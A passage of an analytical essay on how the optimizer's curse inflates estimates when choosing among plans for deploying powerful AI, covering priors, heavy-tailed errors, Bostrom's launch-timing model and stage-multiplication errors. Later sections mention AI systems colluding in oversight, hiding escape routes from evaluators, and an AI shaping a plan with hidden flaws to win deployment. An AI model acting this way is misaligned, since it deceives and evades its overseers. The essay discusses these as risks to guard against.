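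A common prior would help even more. If the companies differed only in general optimism and all shrank their estimates toward the same 2%, as strongly as in the running example, their differences would shrink to a fifth and the chance that any of them deploys would be below 1%. In practice they would probably disagree about the prior too.

The companies' willingness to deploy also lowers the value of waiting. If the other four go by their own estimates, there is a 72% chance that at least one of them deploys. For the fifth company, w then falls from 5% to about 3.6%, the weighted average of 5% if the others all hold back and 3% if any of them deploys. Each company that seems likely to act gives the others more reason to act first. An agreement that lets companies see that the others are holding back removes some of that pressure, even if it changes nobody's opinion of the plan.

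### When doom seems nearly certain

The argument that people facing near-certain doom have little to lose by trying a long shot holds only if waiting has a smaller chance of success than the plan. If a plan has a true 3% chance of success and its failure would be final, the actor has to be more than 97% sure that waiting ends in catastrophe. Being 95% sure may feel much the same as being 99% sure, but the plan triples humanity's chances if w, the chance that waiting avoids catastrophe, is 1%, and lowers them if w is 5%. The argument therefore depends on a precise estimate of w in the range where w is hardest to estimate precisely.

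Yudkowsky is about as pessimistic as anyone in the field, yet he has warned against desperate plans. In "Death with Dignity", posted around April Fools' Day in 2022, he wrote that humanity would very probably not survive. He proposed that people try to raise the log-odds of survival, and he called each gain "dignity". He wrote the post partly to discourage wishful thinking. Someone who can't bear the odds may assume that one convenient thing is true, because otherwise all is lost, and plan around it. Good luck usually comes in some other form, and a person who has bet everything on one miracle can't use it.

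Yudkowsky was especially suspicious of plans that break ordinary ethical rules for a tiny gain in the odds. In the comments on the post, a reader asked about long shots that people had rejected as too risky, saying that a cornered rat should always fight. Yudkowsky replied that he would be more cheerful about long shots that did no damage when they failed, since harmful ones would also destroy the futures in which there was still hope. In the terms used here, the reader had left out w, and Yudkowsky was asking for a high r. When others proposed drastic ways to gain a few years, he asked how likely the world was to survive after that. A plan with a 20% chance of gaining six years adds little if the world then has a 10% chance of surviving.

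His warning is stronger when someone chooses among many extreme plans. The one that seems to offer a small gain will often do harm, because when true gains are near zero or negative, a small positive estimate can easily be an error.

Many readers disliked the post's tone. In a reply, *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish calls the framing demotivating and depressing, though he doesn't dispute that people should maximise the log-odds of survival. He proposes an alternative from card games, where a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win the game, and the player makes the moves that would work if one of them came up. A critic worried that this would encourage people to do crazy or violent things. Ladish answered that too few people trying to devise good plans was a bigger problem than people devising dangerous ones.

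Both of them may be right about different people. But the card-game metaphor can mislead an actor choosing a deployment plan, because a card player knows how many winning cards are left in the deck, while the actor has only noisy estimates of its outs. The metaphor also assumes that w is zero, meaning that the player loses nothing extra by trying.

Another objection concerned log-odds as a goal. Suppose one plan has an equal chance of giving a 0.1% or a 1% probability of survival, and another gives 0.5% for certain. The first plan is better, because its average probability is 0.55%. But averaging its log-odds gives the equivalent of 0.32%, so someone maximising average log-odds would reject it. Yudkowsky answered that log-odds are a guide for small, repeated steps, and that the probability itself is what counts in the long run. A deployment is one large step, so the actor should do its error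 calculations in log-odds but compare s and w as probabilities.

### Bostrom on when to launch

The break-even formulas give survival after deployment and survival after waiting the same value. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, instead counts the expected remaining years of life of people alive now, and sets future generations aside. He assumes that the average person has about 40 years left without superintelligence, and that a failed launch would kill everyone at once. After a successful launch, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of around 1,400 years.

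Launching now is better than never launching if the chance of success times 1,400 years is more than 40 years. The chance must therefore exceed 40/1,400, or 2.9%, so under Bostrom's model launching is worthwhile even with a risk of death of up to 97%. A plan with an estimated 10% chance of success easily passes, with an expected 140 years of life. At the corrected 3%, it gives an expected 42 years, hardly better than the 40 that people already have.

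This bar is low for a different reason than in the running example. Bostrom compares launching with a world where nobody launches and people live out ordinary lives, and he accepts a low probability of success because the gain would be so large. If success added only 20 years of life, its probability would have to exceed 67%, and the long shot would fall short of that with or without a correction.

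A choice between launching now and never launching also leaves out the possibility of launching later, when the technology is safer. Bostrom therefore also calculates the best delay. Let p₀ be the risk of catastrophe if the actor launches today, and c the rate at which safety work reduces it. Let h₀ be today's yearly death rate (1/40) and h₁ the rate after a success (1/1,400). The delay that maximises expected years of life is:

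t = (1/c) · ln( p₀·(h₀ + c) / (h₀ − h₁) )

If the expression inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the actor should launch at once.

Overestimating the chance of success shortens the delay, by an amount that depends on the initial estimate. Suppose safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. An actor that estimates an 80% chance of success would wait about eight months. If those odds were too high by a factor of four, the true chance would be 50%, and the best delay would be more than nine years. For a long shot, the same error barely changes the best delay. It is 15 years if the chance of success is 10% and just under 16 if it is 3%, because the risk rises only from 90% to 97%.

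Yudkowsky would object that nobody can wait 15 years while others are building the same technology. The formula can allow for that by counting the danger from rivals as part of today's death rate. If there is a 50% chance each year that somebody else's AI kills everyone, the best delay falls to about four months at a 10% chance of success and about a year at 3%. An actor that believed the inflated estimate would then launch eight months too early and have considerably fewer expected years of life than if it had waited.

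These figures depend on how Bostrom models safety progress. A year's work removes a tenth of the 97% risk, leaving about 87%, so the chance of success rises from 3% to nearly 13%. Someone who expects alignment to be very hard would probably not expect such quick improvement, and if the chance of success stays near 3%, waiting gains nothing. However, Bostrom expects especially fast progress just after the first system capable of a full launch exists, because researchers can then study the real thing. In his more detailed models, the best policy is therefore often to move quickly to that point and then pause for some months or a few years.

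A pause also gives the actor time to test its system. In one version of the model, the actor starts by giving equal weight to seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. One pass lowers the actor's average estimate of the risk from 50% to about 20%, and the best policy is to launch early after repeated passes and hold back after failures. But the actor has to count every result. A system with a 95% risk passes only one test in 20, but an actor that repeats the test up to 14 times and stops at the first pass has about an even chance of getting one.

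Bostrom doesn't draw a policy recommendation from his models, partly because no single actor controls the timing. A pause might drive development into secret or military projects, or last so long that it becomes a permanent ban. He is more favourable to a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions, since this pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months, so a developer that needed the full year in the example above would have to persuade at least one rival to wait too.

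## When the correction fails

Shrinkage gets the winning plan's chance of success right on average if the actor has the right prior, the errors are independent and roughly normal, and nobody wrote the plans to exploit those errors. An actor choosing between deployment plans can't count on any of these conditions. Suppose waiting offers a 5% chance of survival and a failed deployment would be final, so the actor will deploy only if a plan's chance is above 5%. The corrected estimate in the running example is 2.8%, well below that threshold, but a different prior or a different kind of error can put the estimate for the same plan above it.

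### A different prior, a different decision

Keep the winner's estimate at 10% and σ at 1, and change only the prior:

| Prior centre | τ | Corrected chance | Mean chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 0.5 | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| 2% | 1 | 4.5% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 0.5 | 5.8% | 6.2% |

The last column averages probabilities rather than log-odds, so it is the one to compare with the bar. The actor should wait under the first two priors and deploy under the last two. In the third row, the plan passes only because the wider prior puts more probability on the plan being very good, which raises the mean.

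The actor can't find out which row it is in by studying the plan harder. If the reference class is ten failed projects, the rule described earlier gives a prior centre of 4.5%, and the plan's corrected chance is 5.3%. With twenty failed projects, the centre is 2.4% and the corrected chance is 3.2%. The decision to deploy would depend on whether ten old engineering projects were similar enough to count.

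An early version of *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* warns that Bayesian analysis is sensitive to the prior, and arguably more so after selection. A winner's estimate usually lies far from the centre, so the correction is large and a wrong τ causes a large error.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post on Smith and Winkler's paper, argues that people are likely to choose priors that are too wide, because a wide prior seems the natural way to express ignorance. If the true τ is 0.5 and the actor uses 1, it keeps half of the winner's lead when it should keep a fifth, and the odds stay too high by a factor of 1.7. The post also explains how Bayesian correction can remove the curse even with a nearly flat prior, which leaves every estimate almost unchanged. If the true values really were spread that widely, the best option would nearly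 always have the highest estimate, and there would be hardly any curse to remove. The bias remains only when the actor's prior is wider than the real spread.

### Chris Smith's objection

Chris Smith, a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell (and not the Smith of Smith and Winkler), thinks priors for questions like this are mostly invented. In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (Coverage Critic, 2019), Chris Smith accepts Bayesian correction for an organisation that has many past estimates and has measured the results of the same activities. Chris Smith calls correction without such data a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for swapping a hard problem for a simple method that requires something we don't have.

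The essay gives the example of an atheist who puts the chance that an all-powerful god exists at 2%, but can't explain why it isn't 4% or 0.5%. The actor could also defend centring its prior on any of these figures, which would turn its 10% estimate into 2.8%, 4.8% or 0.9% respectively. Chris Smith also tries to guess the chance of seeing whole-brain emulation within a lifetime, answering first 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and then 1 in 1,000 as a compromise. An actor might need that number, because brain emulation is one of the options in Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap.

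Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, suggested relying on an intuitive prior that draws on more experience than anyone can write down. Chris Smith answers that a person who had such a prior could sketch it and do the calculation. In his view, someone who can't is using ordinary critical thinking, and calling it Bayesian gives it undeserved authority.

The standard reply, which the essay quotes from Nate Soares, is that anyone who has to act must eventually turn uncertainty into a probability. Chris Smith denies this, and people do make plenty of sensible decisions without assigning probabilities. But an actor that takes the 10% at face value behaves as if its prior were completely flat, and one that ignores the estimate behaves as if τ were zero. Both are worse guesses than those in the table. The objection is therefore a stronger argument against relying on a single precise prior than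 against correcting the estimate at all.

An actor can respond by trying a range of priors. Across the four in the table, the plan's mean chance runs from 1% to 6.2%. Whichever of these priors is right, the actor should wait if waiting offers a 10% chance and deploy if it offers 0.5%. The choice depends on the prior only when waiting offers between about 1% and 6%, as it does in the running example.

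Chris Smith's advice includes favouring options that look good under several different models. His example is insecticide-treated bed nets. Randomised trials show that they save lives, malaria deaths tend to fall where programmes distribute them, and separate evidence supports each step from the insecticide to fewer bites. A deployment plan could have similar support if an engineering analysis, small-scale tests and the historical record all favoured it. But the lines of reasoning must be able to fail independently, and an actor that picks the plan that the most models favour is still selecting partly for luck.

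A stricter policy is to refuse to deploy whenever reasonable priors disagree about the decision. Refusing means waiting, which has its own risks. The policy makes sense while waiting leaves the choice open and gives the actor time to narrow the range, but it makes less sense when a rival is weeks away from launching something worse. At that point the actor might as well average over its priors. Equal weights give about 4%, and reaching 5% would require putting roughly three quarters of the weight on the two most favourable priors. Those weights are invented too, but the actor can at least see how much optimism it needs.

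### When a very high score means little

When errors are normally distributed, a plan with a higher estimate is always a better bet, even after the correction. In the running example, a plan estimated at 50% is still a better bet than one estimated at 10%. This is no longer true if errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors, though rare, are much more common than under a normal distribution.

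The clearest results come from work on training language models. Developers often train a model to produce answers that score highly on a second, imperfect model of what people want. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats this score as true value plus an independent error, and examines the average true value of answers scoring above a threshold. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values have sufficiently lighter tails, this average falls back to the average of all answers as the threshold rises. If the errors have very light tails, as normal errors do, and true value has no upper limit, the average rises without limit.

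If errors are normally distributed, an extreme score most likely comes from a fairly large error combined with a fairly good plan, because a huge error is so improbable. Huge errors are less improbable when the distribution is heavy-tailed, so error alone can produce the extreme score.

Suppose the errors in the running example follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom instead of a normal distribution, while the prior stays at 2% with a τ of 0.5. The middle of the t distribution looks much like the normal curve, but errors of 5 or more in log-odds occur about 1.5% of the time, whereas they practically never occur under a normal curve with a σ of 1.

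| Estimate | Corrected, normal errors | Corrected, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 4.3% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 6.4% | 2.3% |

With heavy-tailed errors, no estimate can raise the plan's corrected chance of success much above 2.6%, and a plan estimated at 90% is slightly less likely to succeed than one estimated at 10%.

*Too Much Good News is Bad News* (Cunningham, 2024) gives an everyday example. If a company tests a change to its website and measures an improvement of 2%, give or take 1%, the result is persuasive, but if it measures 50% with the same margin of error, somebody probably set up the test wrongly. *How much do you believe your results* (Eric Neyman, 2023) considers a similar case, in which a reader of many medical trials doesn't know how noisy each one is. The most encouraging result is a moderately good one, and it should lead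 the reader to expect a treatment only about as good as the 72nd percentile of all treatments. A more spectacular result mainly suggests that the trial was noisy.

Exceptionally good plans would have the opposite effect. A reader of *How much do you believe your results* objected that if the best option is ten standard deviations better than the average, normal errors hardly matter. The Meta team's hybrid shrinkage relies on the same idea. Nobody knows whether deployment plans are like this. Yudkowsky thinks a team able to avoid near-certain death could probably get the risk below 5%, which suggests that a few plans may be far better than the rest.

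Suppose one plan in a hundred has a true chance of 50%, and the others follow the usual prior. A plan estimated at 50% would then succeed about 42% of the time with normally distributed errors, but about 14% of the time with the heavy-tailed errors. A plan estimated at 10% would succeed about 3% of the time in either case, much as before. So whether the errors are heavy-tailed matters a great deal for very high estimates, but very little for the modest ones that long shots usually get.

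An actor can look for heavy tails in its own table of scores. Under normal errors, a remainder of more than three standard deviations should turn up about once in 370 assessments, so two or three among fifty would be a warning. Ranking plans by the median of several evaluators' scores instead of the mean limits the harm from one extreme score. It also helps to check the top plan's assessment for a single large mistake because, as Cunningham explains, an outlier from a sum of heavy-tailed parts usually has one big cause rather than the many small ones typical of thin-tailed parts.

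Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two publicly available reward models looked consistent with light tails, and a deliberate search for text that one of them would overrate raised the score only modestly. This is mildly encouraging about those models, but human estimates of deployment plans may behave quite differently.

### A theory that everyone shares

The evaluators may all rely on the same mistaken theory of how AI systems work. If that theory raises the winning plan's estimated log-odds by 1, shrinking the estimate toward an outside prior leaves only a fifth of the error in the running example. Shrinking it toward the average of the actor's own estimates leaves all of the error, as shown earlier.

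Adding evaluators weakens the protection that an outside prior gives against errors they share. Averaging more estimates reduces noise, so the actor rightly shrinks the average less toward the prior. As a result, 56% of a shared error remains with five evaluators and 96% with a hundred.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how large these illusory gains can be. They studied methods that choose the best decisions with a statistical model and then estimate the improvement with a model. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported such improvements, 53 used this approach. They then simulated assigning refugees to cities, in a setting where no assignment could raise employment above what random assignment achieves. The standard method still reported a gain of around 60%. Published studies of refugee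 assignment had claimed gains of 22% to 75%.

Sample splitting removes only random errors. If the model has the wrong form, both halves of the data lead to the same mistake, and the optimiser chooses assignments that the mistake makes look better than they are. A model can also be accurate for the decisions people made in the past but badly wrong about the unusual ones an optimiser picks. Getting stable results when resampling the data doesn't show that the gains are real, since the false gains in the simulation were stable too.

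For the same reason, new evaluators can't correct the winner's estimate if they hold the same theory. Trust in AI oversight is an obvious candidate for such a mistake. Evaluators may have seen AI systems check each other's work successfully many times, but only when the systems were too weak to gain much by colluding. To judge a plan that hands research over to far more capable systems, they would have to extrapolate well beyond the range anyone has tested.

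One way to look for the problem is to ask each evaluator separately which assumption, if false, would lower their estimate most. If they all give the same answer, their agreement is worth little more than one opinion about that assumption. The actor can then estimate the plan's chance of success both if the assumption is true and if it is false. If the corrected chance is 6% when it is true and 0.5% when it is false, and waiting offers 5% either way, the actor has to be at least 82% sure of the assumption before it deploys.

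The better remedy is evidence that doesn't depend on the theory. Bastani and colleagues recommend judging a new policy by real outcomes in past cases where chance produced the decisions the policy would have made. After hearing their criticism privately, one of the refugee-assignment teams developed such estimates. An actor has no past deployments to use, but it can test parts of a plan. For example, it might secretly instruct some of its AI systems to sabotage a research project and see whether the others report them. A failed test would be very informative, but a pass would be less so because the systems might behave differently when the stakes are real.

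### Estimates that start too low

The main danger discussed so far is that the correction leaves an estimate too high. But if the original estimate was too low, shrinking it can make it less accurate.

Analysts often divide a plan into steps, estimate the chance that each will succeed, and multiply the estimates. Yudkowsky distrusts this method and named its typical misuse the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with the forecaster Nate Silver, who argued in August 2015 that Donald Trump had to pass six stages to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. By late March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

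A low forecast for a surprising event isn't necessarily a mistake, but low estimates for the later stages are more likely to be one. A candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so the remaining stages should look easier. People find it hard to revise their view that much when they only imagine the earlier wins. They also overlook alternative routes and are reluctant to give any single step a probability close to 100%.

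Consider a plan to stop rival AI projects that needs seven things to go right:

1. The AI does what its makers intend.
2. It finds a workable method.
3. The leadership approves the method in time.
4. The AI gets access to what it needs.
5. The method stops every rival.
6. Nobody responds with a war.
7. Governments keep new projects from starting.

An analyst gives each of a plan's seven steps a 72% chance of success, and multiplying these together gives the plan a 10% chance. But success in the first step means the AI is trustworthy, and success in the second means it is also very capable, both of which make the remaining steps more likely to succeed. If each of the last six steps has an 85% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the plan's chance is 0.72 × 0.85⁶, or 27%.

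If the true figure is 27%, the original estimate of 10% was already too low, and shrinkage lowers it further to 2.8%. An actor with a 5% threshold for deploying would rightly have deployed on the original estimate, but would wait on the corrected one.

The 27% may be only a better estimate, which would still need shrinking. An outside prior centred on 2% brings it down to 3.5%, so fixing the steps hardly changes the decision. Fixing them matters much more if the actor took its prior from the plans' own estimates. If the analysts had made the same mistake with all ten plans, fixing it would move the prior's centre from 2% to 6.4% and the winner's corrected chance from 2.8% to 8.8%.

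Yudkowsky calls multiplying stage probabilities "a doomed methodology" and says he never uses it. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate of the chance that a frozen body can later be revived was one of Yudkowsky's bad examples, defends the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy* (jefftk 2016). He points out that his estimate did use conditional probabilities, and that businesses routinely predict sales by multiplying the share of customers who get through each stage. Dividing a plan into steps also counters people's habit of expecting projects to go smoothly. Kaufman concedes that it is hard to imagine the earlier successes vividly enough. He asks for more examples of the method working or failing, and two examples are too few to show how often it misleads.

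Multiplying the steps' conditional probabilities correctly gives the chance that they all happen, as a commenter on *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* notes. The errors come from treating an optional step as necessary, or from judging a later step as if the earlier ones hadn't happened. An actor can check for both. If all seven steps have much the same probability, the analyst probably didn't condition on the earlier ones. The actor can also ask a new evaluator to estimate the chance that the first four steps all succeed, without showing the separate figures. Those figures multiply to 27%, so an answer of 50% would suggest that dividing the plan so finely had lowered the estimate.

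But an estimate can rise for a bad reason. An advocate who leaves out three necessary steps and gives the remaining four 72% each will also arrive at 27%. Before accepting a higher figure, the actor should check that any missing step has a substitute.

Comparing the winner with other plans helps distinguish the optimizer's curse from careless multiplication of stage probabilities. The curse inflates the winner's estimate in particular, while careless multiplication lowers the estimate for every plan with many steps. The actor can have new evaluators reassess the winner and a few randomly chosen plans without multiplying stage probabilities. If the winner's estimate falls and the others stay about the same, selection was the main problem. If all the estimates rise, the main problem was multiplication. Both problems can affect the same plan, since each step adds its own error. Seven independent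 errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.3 in the logarithm of the probability, combine to give a standard deviation of about 0.8. That is enough for the winner to often owe its rank to lucky errors, even when every plan on the list is underrated.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error, in which listing many ways for something to happen makes it seem too likely. This can distort the value of waiting. An actor that lists ten routes to catastrophe, gives each a 25% chance and treats them as independent will put its chance of survival at about 6%. If most of the routes depend on AI being very hard to control, they will tend to occur together or not at all, and the chance of survival could be much higher.

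### Plans written to score well

The formulas for the overestimate treat each plan's error as random, with an average of zero. That may be fair when authors describe what they think will work, but it's wrong when they tailor their plans to what evaluators like, whether they are advocates seeking approval or AI systems producing hundreds of candidates.

Suppose an AI writes thirty equally good versions of each of the ten plans in the running example. For each plan, it submits the version that a simulated evaluator rates highest. If the simulation captures half the variance of the real evaluators' errors, every submitted plan is already overrated by about 1.44 in log-odds before anyone compares it with the others. The top plan's estimated chance of success will be about 27%, while its true chance will be about 3%.

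An actor that knows only about the ten submitted plans would subtract 1.38, the formula's correction for ten plans, and conclude that the top plan has an 8% chance. It would then deploy a plan that should have failed the 5% test. Shrinking toward the average of the submitted plans would give an even worse estimate, about 10%. The outside prior works best, giving a corrected chance of 3.5%. The formula would also have given a nearly correct estimate if the actor had known about all 300 drafts and used that number.

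Counting drafts isn't always enough, because an author who gets feedback can change the passages that worried the evaluators, and may achieve in a few revisions what would take thousands of blind variations. As the author gets better at this, the estimate depends less on the plan's merit, so the right value of k approaches zero and the actor is left with its prior.

The chosen plan can even be worse than the centre of the prior. Kwa and colleagues note that their results assume errors are independent of true value, which they think is probably false in practice. They also note that pushing hard on an imperfect measure can reduce true value when the two conflict. For example, a plan's author might delete a section about how the AI could escape its controls. The plan's estimated chance of success would rise because evaluators see fewer problems, but its true chance would fall because nobody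 prepares for an escape.

The closest evidence comes from a study of research ideas. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, some by human experts and some by a language model. Reviewers scored the ideas before and after execution. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which summarizes the study, overall scores fell by 1.98 points for the AI's ideas and 0.63 for the human ideas. For expected effectiveness, the AI's ideas scored 6.00 before execution, compared with 4.83 for the human ideas. After execution, they scored 4.13, compared with 4.78, but this difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had changed only details of the experiments, so poor execution of good ideas probably doesn't explain the drop.

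Those models were much weaker than current ones, and the methods from Chen and colleagues' AI agents held up in a separate audit. The study shows that the error in a score can depend on who wrote the idea, though it doesn't show that the model was trying to please reviewers. An actor that put human and AI plans on one list and shrank all their scores by the same amount would have favoured the AI's ideas because of an advantage that vanished in practice.

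To find out how much of a plan's score comes from the writing, the actor can have a neutral person rewrite every plan in the same format, with the same headings for costs and ways to fail, and give the new versions to different evaluators. It can also have a few of the author's rejected drafts, chosen at random, scored. If drafts with the same substance score far below the submitted version, the difference measures the inflation. Choosing the evaluators only after the plans are final makes it harder to write for their particular tastes, though not for tastes that all experts share. Because the author has been working toward baseline approval, the actor should also pay some people only for finding reasons the plan would fail.

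These measures are weakest against an AI system that seeks deployment for its own ends. Such a system might judge what will convince its evaluators better than they can, and it could write a plan with a flaw that none of them can see. The actor can let it suggest ideas, but the estimate should come from people and tests that the system can't influence. If nobody can assess the plan without the system's help, the plan's high score is no reason to move away from the prior.
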